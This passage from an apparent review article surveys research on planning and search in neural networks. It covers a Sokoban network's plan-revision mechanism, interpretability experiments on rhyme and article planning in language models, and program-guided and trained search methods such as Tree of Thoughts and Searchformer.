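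The network builds and revises a plan in four steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers to continue straight ahead over turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
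4. Where two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level where a box could reach its target equally well by moving down then right or right then down. Both paths were visible in the activations at first, but only one remained active after about two moves. When the researchers removed the connections between the channels for the two directions, both paths stayed active.

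This network represents several options, extends them, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest. Intervening on its plan changes what it does. Taufeeque and colleagues present it as an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that searches with an objective of its own. The search is easier to identify than the objective. Each step slightly reduces the reward in training, but the numbers in the path channels do not measure a path's length. The network tends to choose short paths only because they connect a box to its target sooner.

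DRC's architecture makes this kind of search much easier to learn than it would be for Leela. DRC applies the same three layers three times before every move and carries its plan over to the next move, so ten moves allow 90 layers of planning. It also uses the same small set of weights on every square, so a rule for extending a path by one step works everywhere and at any stage. Taufeeque and colleagues made these rules 1.4 times as strong, which enabled a network trained only on 10-by-10 levels to solve a 40-by-40 level. Leela's 15 layers each have their own weights, and its network starts again from the position alone at every move.

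## Planning of later words in language models

Unlike a chess network, which picks from a few dozen legal moves and is trained to favor those that tend to win, a language model can continue a poem with any token in its vocabulary, and its basic training rewards only good predictions of the next token. Yet some text seems to need preparation. The second line of a couplet has to end in a rhyme and still make sense, which is hard if the writer ignores the rhyme until the last word. Rhyme has become the usual test of whether language models prepare for later words, because researchers know in advance roughly where the rhyming word will come and how it must sound.

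### Decoding a later word is not enough

The earliest evidence came from probes. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), one probe on GPT-2's activations could predict the most likely tokens four positions ahead, but only at some layers. Similar experiments found little signal in small models and a modest signal in larger ones. Researchers choose how far ahead a probe predicts, so these results do not show how far ahead the model prepares.

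Activations that encode information about later text may not show that a model is preparing to write it. *ParaScopes* (2025), which studies such activations, mentions a rival "breadcrumbs" explanation. On this view, the model computes something because it helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful for predicting later ones.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give a simple counterexample. Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 6, a probe could easily predict that 14 will come four numbers later, although the model only ever adds 2 to the last number. They therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model that has read n tokens plans for a later word or concept t if it has a representation of t that meets two conditions:

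1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write words before t that make t fit.

The second condition excludes many cases that meet the first. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" before any capital, so this case fails the second condition.

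Probes show that a model's activations contain more information about a later word when the form of the text, such as rhyme, constrains that word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on passages from a large general text collection and found that accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better. Probing does not change anything in the model, however, so this result satisfies neither condition.

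### Candidate rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provided the first causal evidence that a language model plans later words. When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write a rhyming line by choosing each word as it comes and finding a rhyme only at the end, or by choosing the rhyme first and writing towards it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team expected the first method. They expected to find two parallel paths that met at the last word, one making sure that it rhymed and the other that it made sense.

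The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through a feature circuit. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a version of the transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers, with 30 million features in total. The circuit ran through three places in the text:

1. At "it", the end of the first line, features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et" were active.
2. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these sound features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".
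3. At the end of the second line, the features from the line break strengthened others that promote the output "rabbit".

A feature circuit describes a substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this one by changing activations in the original model. They suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it changed the final word only at the line break, several words before the output. This is surprising because an injected feature would normally affect the output most easily from the last token, where it can raise a word's score directly.

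The "rabbit" features at the line break also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. In the circuit for "like", they promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit". They also resampled the whole line 500 times per experiment and found that its structure changed to fit the new ending. The model therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions in this couplet.

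In a broader test, researchers injected the model's feature for "rabbit" or "green" as it completed a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. In a poem about a silver moon, it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare". The feature may represent the animal as much as the word, or the examples may not all meet the stated criterion.

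It is less clear how often the model plans without such help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. For the rest, they could not tell whether the transcoder had missed such features or the model had not planned. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried across all tasks, and they describe their case studies as existence proofs from a biased sample. The study therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but gives only a rough idea of how often it does.

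### Choosing an article before its noun

A much shorter plan is enough to choose between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", but the model has to write the article before the noun that determines its form.

Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All five chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the largest did equally well with "an", which is rarer. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models in between improved gradually with size. In a second task, the smaller models sometimes identified the later word but failed to choose an earlier word that agreed with it. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained but still produced phrases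 like "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the feature circuit for the accountant example started with features for accountants, which were active at "is". These strengthened features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn strengthened features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in cases where a model had succeeded, and the correct article became less likely. They also multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, which made the correct article much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features had no such benefit.

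Both interventions affected almost only the "an" cases. This makes sense if the model defaults to "a" and needs information about the noun only to choose "an". The mid-sized models seem to have a less reliable version of the same mechanism, since far fewer planning features were active in the "an" cases they got wrong than in those they got right.

Some of these effects could have a simpler explanation, which is that the "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" directly, just because the two have similar vectors. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features while changing the planning features. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through intermediate features. Another possible objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also use planning features for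 "is 1 dog left", which is a much less plausible unit.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found similar effects in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each pair, they averaged the activations at the question mark over questions that lead to each noun, then subtracted the first noun's average from the second's. Adding this difference to the activations for a new question made the models answer with the second noun more often. In all 23 models, it also shifted the preceding article towards the form that noun needs.

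Maar and colleagues measured whether steering a model towards a noun shifts its articles, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chooses the right article unaided. The steering result therefore need not contradict the finding that the smallest Qwen models always write "a". The steering experiment does not show how the shift happens. Its two sets of questions lead to answers that differ in both noun and article, so the average difference between the sets may contain information about the article itself. The test with frozen features gives better evidence that the noun determines the article, though only in the Qwen models.

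### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

An article comes just one word before its noun, but a rhyming line of verse may require planning several words ahead. To study this longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had the Qwen models complete the couplets. The largest model's couplets rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme.

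The feature circuits in the larger models looked more like improvisation than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the first line ended in "stayed" and the model ended the second with "laid". The model wrote the first half of the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that signal the approaching end of a line then became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active. Attention copied this sound information forward, which eventually led the model to produce "laid".

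To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound features at the end of a couplet's first line. They multiplied the original features by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 14-billion-parameter model then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, not far below its normal rhyming rate, and the wording of the second line also changed.

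They then tested whether the steered wording made the new rhyme easier to reach, as it should if the model had written towards that rhyme. They took lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the rhyme about equally often from either line. The models therefore planned forward but showed little backward planning, although the results for the two largest leaned slightly in the expected direction.

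Backward planning was more common over short distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before it wrote "in the night". To steer models toward a chosen word, Hanna and Ameisen added such features while the models continued simple children's stories. The larger models more often adapted their wording, producing whole phrases that ended in the chosen word. But few outputs contained the word, adapted the context and stayed coherent all at once, and the results were sensitive to the strength of the steering.

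Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about couplets. They used ten groups of rhyming words and calculated a steering vector for moving from one group to another:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

The averages came from 85 opening lines per group. The vector was added at a single token near the end of the first line, and the models generated 50 completions for each of 20 further lines. They produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, except for the models that were weakest at rhyming. In one example, a line that began "Soaring above" originally ended "where true joy will sing", but ended "bathed in a golden light" when the model was steered towards "-ight".

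Maar and colleagues test for backward planning by removing the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second. The model then predicts the missing word with no sign that it should rhyme with anything. In every model, the prediction belonged to the original rhyme group more often than expected by chance. When the line had been written under steering, the prediction matched the new rhyme at similar rates. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning occurs in all of these models, though it is weaker in the smaller ones.

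The two tests differ in how much preparation they require. A line can pass the guessing test even if only its last few words suggest the rhyme. For example, "light" is a good guess after "bathed in a golden", whether or not the model had planned the word when it wrote "Soaring". Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is harder to pass because the steered line has to make the new rhyme more likely than the original line does. The comparison may also miss small effects, because the model is still strongly steered when it finishes both lines.

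Maar and colleagues' own analysis of Gemma2 9B suggests that much of the preparation for the rhyme happens late in the second line. Two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into that line. Copying only those heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they made a significant difference only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second line. This is compatible with the local planning that Hanna and Ameisen found.

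The studies also use different definitions of a plan. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later word. A representation of the sound of the first line's last word fits this definition, because the later word will share that sound. But the sound also belongs to a word already in the text, and any model that rhymes has to get it from there. Changing the representation can therefore change the rhyme even in a model that retrieves the sound only when producing the rhyming word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the features represented particular words that had not yet appeared.

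### From the last word to the line break

Altering a model's activations at the line break helps to distinguish these cases. This should change the rhyme if the model has already processed the rhyme information and stored it there, but should do little if the model reads the sound from the first line's last word whenever it needs it.

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families by activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first lines ended in "fright" and "fear". When they copied the activation from "fear" into the other prompt, a model might complete its line with "someone would appear". The table shows how often some of the models switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations at one position in all layers.

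| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In its early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme, while patching the line break did not. This reversed around layer 30, and at layer 33 patching the line break alone redirected 63% of completions (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). Size alone cannot explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and did not show this change.

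In all three families, probes could more easily decode information about the rhyme at the line break as models grew. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had clear probe signals there, but replacing those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme. These two models store information about the rhyme at the line break without using it to choose the rhyme.

Ma and Rui also traced how the information reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They first ran the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced, and recorded the outputs of selected attention heads at the line break. They then ran the unmodified prompt and inserted only those outputs. Using five heads in layers 28 and 30 redirected 57% of completions, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect. Adding heads beyond the best five did not help, and with fifteen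 heads the rate fell to 32%.

These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% between pairs. The prompts also supplied the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment could not show whether the plan shapes the beginning of a line. It also does not show that Gemma-3-27B has chosen a rhyming word by the time it reaches the line break. The five heads may only copy the required sound there, and the model may choose the word later.

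Maar and colleagues' results on position agree with this. Steering at the last word worked in all their models, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two studies describe nearly the same behaviour, but one treats successful steering at the last word as evidence of planning, while the other uses the line break to identify a separate planning site.

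Attempts to reproduce the Claude result in small models show how easy it is to confuse the two positions in an experiment. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed Anthropic's method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts that were four-line poems without the last word. In Gemma, suppressing one rhyme and injecting "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only at a single token. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this as a replication.

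That token was the last one in the prompt, not the line break. A July correction acknowledged this and added that interventions at the line break have no causal effect on the rhyme in these models. The original version had also concluded that ordinary steering vectors cannot reveal rhyme planning, but it applied them at the end of the prompt, when most of the last line was already written. Maar and colleagues applied theirs at the end of the previous rhyming line.

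*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found that steering at the line break did not affect the rhyme in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, three of these models wrote the whole last line under steering at the line break before it. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the town, she went about," but the line still ended in the original rhyme. The intervention was strong enough to determine the next word, but its effect disappeared before the end of the line.

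The raw number of lines ending in the new rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, which had looked like a small success. But many of these lines contained the injected word itself, and among lines without it, the number fell from 17 to zero. Checking only the final word in a steering experiment makes it easy to count such insertions as successes.

Transcoder features might be the wrong ones to steer with, so Jacopin also replaced the entire activation at the line break, in every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with the activation from a poem that was identical up to that point except for the last word of the third line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The prompt still contained the original last word, so the model could have retrieved the rhyme from there, as Ma and Rui's small models do. Jacopin calls the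 result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies disappears when their tests are compared directly.

| Study | Models | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a later word at the line break change the ending and the words before it | Found, with planned words visible in about half of poems |
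| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Changed wording makes the new ending easier to reach | Clear for articles, weak for couplets |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | The ending changes, and the line suggests it more often than chance | Found in all models, more weakly in small ones |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Activations at the line break determine the rhyme | Found only in Gemma-3-27B |
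| Jacopin, later study | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | A change at the line break redirects the rhyme | Not found |

Small models carry information about a rhyme forward and may shape the last few words of a line to fit it. Studies of open models have found much less evidence that a model chooses a particular word before starting a line and then writes the whole line to lead up to it. Larger Qwen models show more planning than smaller ones, but models of similar size from different families behave differently, so training or architecture must matter too.

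### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a short English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

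At the line break after "grab it", the descriptions of the model's activations included "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers edited one description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it with enough strength, no completions ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

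The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or extend over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may not fully preserve it.

The descriptions are weaker evidence than the steering. They sometimes include false claims about the text, and the training objective does not require them to be true or even readable. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B by starting the training from implausible descriptions. The trained system reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The word "rabbit" in a description therefore does not establish a plan by itself. The change in the ending under steering shows that something at the line break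 matters.

That change is evidence of forward planning in Opus 4.6 but provides little evidence about backward planning. The word "mouse" fits after "like a" as well as "rabbit" does, so the published example did not require a new sentence structure. The experiment also used a couplet that had been public since March 2025, which Opus 4.6 may have encountered in training. A test on many unfamiliar poems would show whether frontier models plan more regularly than Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

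### Candidate words without visible exploration

Latent planning is a form of look-ahead because the model uses a representation of a later word to choose an earlier one. Whether it is also search depends on what the model does with the alternatives.

The poetry experiments give good evidence that a model can represent more than one option at once. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model switched to "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", so "habit" was a usable alternative. This evidence is stronger than the statistical traces of unused paths that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found in path-finding models, because no intervention tested whether that information had any effect.

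Evidence of exploration is missing. In a search for a line of verse, the states could be partial lines, and each move could add a word. A model searching forwards would extend several openings and test which could reach a rhyme. A model searching backwards might start from "rabbit", extend it to "a starving rabbit" and then "like a starving rabbit", and continue until the phrase joined a sensible opening. The published circuit contains one backward link, from "rabbit" to features for comparisons, which favour "like". A learned association would be enough to explain this link, since animals often follow "like a". The candidate rhyme words also seem to come from a kind of lookup, in which a sound activates several words that contain it.

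A search would also have to compare candidates using the results of exploring them. The published account does not show why the model chose "rabbit" over "habit". The model may have tested which word would give the better line, or "carrot" may have given "rabbit" more activation from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a requirement, such as a very short line or a ban on comparisons, that makes the favoured word unusable only because of the words needed to reach it. If the activity at the line break shifted to the other candidate in many unfamiliar cases of this kind, some form of evaluation would be more likely. A shift in one familiar case could still come from a learned rule.

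The causal mask restricts when such an evaluation could happen, because the words of the second line cannot change the activations at the line break. The model therefore cannot try out half a line and then lower the score of "rabbit" at the line break if the word does not work. It would have to compare the candidates within the layers available at that position, or form a new plan at a later token. In the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied, steering at later tokens had no effect, so that couplet shows no sign of a revised plan.

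Jacopin's replication study uses the word "search" for the stage at which rhyming words appear in the middle layers under the logit lens. These words persist in Gemma 2 2B but fade before the last layer in Llama 3.2 1B, which the paper describes as searching without committing to a result. But a model can produce a list of likely words without any exploration. The causal evidence for a separate commitment stage is also weak. Gemma rhymed in only two of ten couplets with all its layers, in none with layers 22 to 25 removed, and in eight with only the last two layers removed.

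A general search procedure should also work for more than one kind of task. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use distinct mechanisms for choosing articles and writing couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little to answering questions. In both tasks, a representation of the later word influences the words before it, but different components do this. This pattern fits separate learned rules for common situations better than one routine that could plan towards any goal.

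Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning. Such planning is difficult because a model has to learn which earlier words prepare for a particular later word in each kind of context. Training on existing text also supplies the correct earlier words, as it does in path-finding, so a model that fails to predict "an" can still predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, a poor early choice stays in the text and can spoil the result, so Hanna and Ameisen expect this kind of training to encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions.

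## Search spread over many steps, in words or in vectors

While a model writes the second line of a couplet, it cannot change what it computed at the line break, but it can write a line, write that the line doesn't work, and start another. Later passes attend to all of this text, so a failed attempt can affect what the model tries next. Each new token also involves another pass through the same layers, so the number of serial steps is no longer limited by the number of layers. The model can also learn one evaluation routine and apply it at every token, instead of learning it again at each layer.

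Researchers have tried three arrangements for long searches, which differ in what keeps track of the options.

| Arrangement | Where the options are | What chooses the next option to explore |
|---|---|---|
| External search | In the memory of an ordinary program | The program, often using the model's ratings |
| Written search | In the text that the model has written so far | The model, one token at a time |
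| Continuous thought | In vectors that the model feeds back to itself | The model, if it explores at all |

### Choosing the best of several candidates

A small experiment tested how much two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, benefit from writing when they compare options, which is one part of search. Each option was an index, counted from 0, and a list of digits. The models had to find the option with the largest digit at its index.

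| Candidate | Index | Digits | Digit at the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3 |

Here the answer is C. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did best when they explained their reasoning first. When they had to reply with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed, and GPT-4-turbo had some success only if the instructions came before the list.

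The causal mask may explain why the order matters. If the instructions come first, the model can find each candidate's digit at that candidate's tokens, and the last position only has to compare the results. If the instructions come last, the candidates' tokens cannot attend to them, so the last few positions must both find the digits and compare them. To evaluate all the candidates in parallel at a single position, the network would need a separate copy of the evaluation routine for each one.

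However, GPT-4-turbo had almost as much trouble finding the digit for a single candidate when the instructions came last, so comparing candidates may not have been the hard part. The experimenter also spent only a day on the test and did not tune the prompts. The task has no tree to explore, so it tests only evaluation and selection.

### A program that searches with a model's help

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used an ordinary program to run the search and GPT-4 to suggest and rate options. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player uses each of four numbers once and combines them by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

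The program starts with the four numbers and repeats the following steps three times, once for each equation:

1. It asks the model to propose possible next equations.
2. It asks the model three times whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, with "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" as the possible answers.
3. It keeps the five best-rated partial solutions and discards the others.

On 100 relatively hard games, this method solved 74%. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when it wrote a chain of thought. About 60% of the chains failed at the first equation, after which 24 could no longer be reached. The method still solved 45% when it kept only one partial solution at each step instead of five, so much of the gain came from rating several equations before committing to one. Sampling 100 chains of thought per game, and counting the game as solved if any of them was correct,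 raised the rate only to 49%.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes such systems in the terms used for A*. A state is the problem plus the steps written so far. The model generates only a few of a state's successors, and it may generate different ones if asked again. The model's rating serves as the heuristic.

But this rating usually estimates the chance of success instead of the remaining distance. It can be turned into a cost by the formula

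h_cost = −log(h_success)

With natural logarithms, a 50% chance of success becomes a cost of 0.69 and a 5% chance becomes a cost of 3.0. A state one step from the goal can have the same cost as a state ten steps away if the model assigns them the same chance of success. None of the twelve implementations Sharon surveys uses a program to calculate the heuristic from an explicit model of the task. Some other systems run A* itself over a model's reasoning steps, but their estimates may also be too high, so they lose the guarantee of finding the best solution.

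*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the benefits and risks of using a model's judgement in such a search. Its program, SEAL, first asks the model to solve the current state outright and checks the answer. If that fails, the program splits the state into smaller problems, asks the model which are worth pursuing, and explores the most promising first.

| Method | Game of 24: solved | States visited | Blocksworld: solved | States visited |
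|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search without a model | 100% | 1,623 | 100% | 18,532 |
| SEAL with GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 40 | 100% | 161 |
| SEAL with GPT-4o | 99% | 66 | 100% | 81 |

In Blocksworld, a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. The table shows large savings, but in the number of states examined rather than in computation. An ordinary program can examine thousands of arithmetic states with very little computation, while SEAL has to call a large language model to evaluate them.

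A search is complete if it always finds a solution when one exists. SEAL is not complete because the model may reject a state that leads to the only solution. A variant called SEAL-C explores the model's suggestions first and then all the remaining successors, so a bad suggestion can slow the search but can't stop it from finding a solution. SEAL-C solved every problem at each level of difficulty tested, while visiting far fewer states than the searches without a model. The model serves as a heuristic for choosing which states the program explores first.

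These systems are designed to represent, explore and compare options, so, like beam search, they give little evidence about search inside the network. They do show that a language model can supply useful proposals and ratings, which a model searching on its own would also need.

### Models that learn to write a search

A model can also do the search itself, in place of the program. Two-layer transformers can provably carry out depth-first search by writing out one step at a time, though Saparov and colleagues found that small models still had more trouble learning this on larger graphs. In two studies from 2024, researchers trained models on the records of search programs, including the dead ends.

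*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) turned each run of A* into text. Whenever A* added a place to its waiting list or expanded one, the text recorded the place, the cost so far and the heuristic estimate. A transformer then learned to write this record, followed by the shortest plan. With enough training data, it reproduced records thousands of tokens long without error in more than 90% of test mazes.

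Lehnert and colleagues then trained the model to search less, and they call the result Searchformer. For each training puzzle in Sokoban, the box-pushing game, the model wrote 32 versions of the search. If the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan was also shorter than the original record, it replaced that record in the training data. After three rounds, the model's records were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s on the puzzles it solved optimally.

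| Model | Parameters | Sokoban puzzles solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only the plan | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Writes an A* record, then the plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Searchformer, after three rounds | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Writes only the plan | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Writing out the search helped most when training data was scarce or mazes were large. In Sokoban, the small Searchformer matched a plan-only model almost 17 times its size, and the difference in how often they found shortest plans was within the margin of error.

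The shorter records are harder to interpret. A* chooses each place to explore by an explicit rule, but Searchformer chooses it within forward passes, which the record does not show. Searchformer may have learned a better search heuristic, or it may recognise more of the solution at once and so write fewer steps.

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. If each pair of numbers allows one sum, difference, product and quotient, there are 24 possible first operations with four numbers. The three remaining numbers allow 12 operations, and the last two allow 4, so there are 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences. For instance, one can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by calculating 74 − 44 = 30, then 36 − 24 = 12, then 30 − 12 = 18.

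A model with 250 million parameters was trained on 500,000 searches by 12 simple programs. Only 57% of the searches found a solution. A second model was trained on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems, with no searching shown. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% of problems and the second 25.73%, even though the first had seen fewer correct solutions. The first model also had to do its own arithmetic, which the programs had left to a calculator, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

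Gandhi and colleagues left the heuristic values out of the training text, so the model had to learn which branches looked promising. The states it visited did not closely match those of any one program. Further training, which rewarded correct answers or reused the model's own successful searches, raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points.

The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems on which the original search had failed. They may simply have used a strategy that one of the other 12 programs would also have used. They also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 programs could solve, which is better evidence that they went beyond the strategies they had learned from.

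### Exploring an unknown tree

In Countdown, a model can fail because of poor arithmetic or because it explores the wrong branches. Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers in the Dark*, designed a task that tests only the choice of where to explore. The tree is hidden at first. At each step, the model picks a state to visit, and the environment reveals the state's children and an estimate of its value. Rewards are found only at a few of the leaves. A state's true value is

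V(s) = average reward at the leaf reached by moving down from s at random

The model receives a noisy estimate of this, for instance from a few random walks. It can next visit any state in the frontier, which is the set of revealed children it has not yet visited.

Suppose the model has made the following three visits.

| State visited | Estimated value | Children revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.3 | A, B |
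| A | 0.6 | C, D |
| B | 0.2 | E, F |

The frontier is C, D, E and F. A uniform strategy picks each with probability 1/4. A greedy strategy picks C or D because their parent has the higher value. UCT walks down from the root, choosing branches based on both their value and how rarely it has visited them, so it would eventually try E and F even if their parent's value stayed low.

Kim and colleagues prove that a three-layer transformer can carry out the uniform and greedy strategies exactly. For the greedy one, the layers work as follows:

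1. The first layer marks which states the model has visited and which the environment has only revealed.
2. The second finds the unvisited states and gives each the value of its parent.
3. The third selects the state with the highest value.

Strategies that walk down from the root, including UCT, take 12 layers, and the model writes out the path before the state to visit. The vectors must grow with the number of steps T and the number of children B. The three-layer version needs 10 + TB numbers per vector and the 12-layer version needs 26 + 7TB, or 110 and 726 for 50 steps in a binary tree. The proof also uses attention that selects a single best match and feed-forward parts that can compute any function, so training may not produce these solutions.

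The researchers trained eight-layer transformers on 14,000 examples of the strategies in use to see what the models would learn. Each tree had six levels below the root and eight rewarded leaves, and the model could make 50 visits. The trained models earned about the same rewards as the strategies they imitated. They also handled moderately harder problems, such as trees with fewer rewarded leaves, but did worse as the problems became less like those in training.

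Kim and colleagues then compared the probabilities that each model and the strategy it imitated gave to every possible next state. The uniform and greedy models matched their strategies closely. The models that imitated strategies starting from the root did not, although they earned similar rewards to those strategies. One likely reason is that the training examples included only the state visited, not the path to it, so the model had to compute the path within a single step. A model that finds as many rewards as UCT may therefore use a different procedure.

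Language models with no training for this task did poorly. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, did about as well as the uniform strategy and did worse in its reasoning mode. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a more realistic task, in which it had to reach a target academic paper by moving from paper to paper. The training examples came from searches in which UCT chose the moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied the judgements.

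| Model | Share of runs that reached the target | With UCT choosing the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.262 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 0.500 | 0.548 |

The results in the table support a narrower conclusion than Kim and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning unlocks the model's ability to search. In this task, the model also rated the papers itself. When UCT chose the moves for the original model, the success rate hardly rose, so poor choices of where to go next were not its main problem. With UCT choosing the moves for both models, the fine-tuned model's success rate was still nearly double the original's, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably better ratings. The reported uncertainty is 0.07 to 0.08 for each figure, so the small differences between the columns mean little.

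### Backtracking and planning in reasoning models

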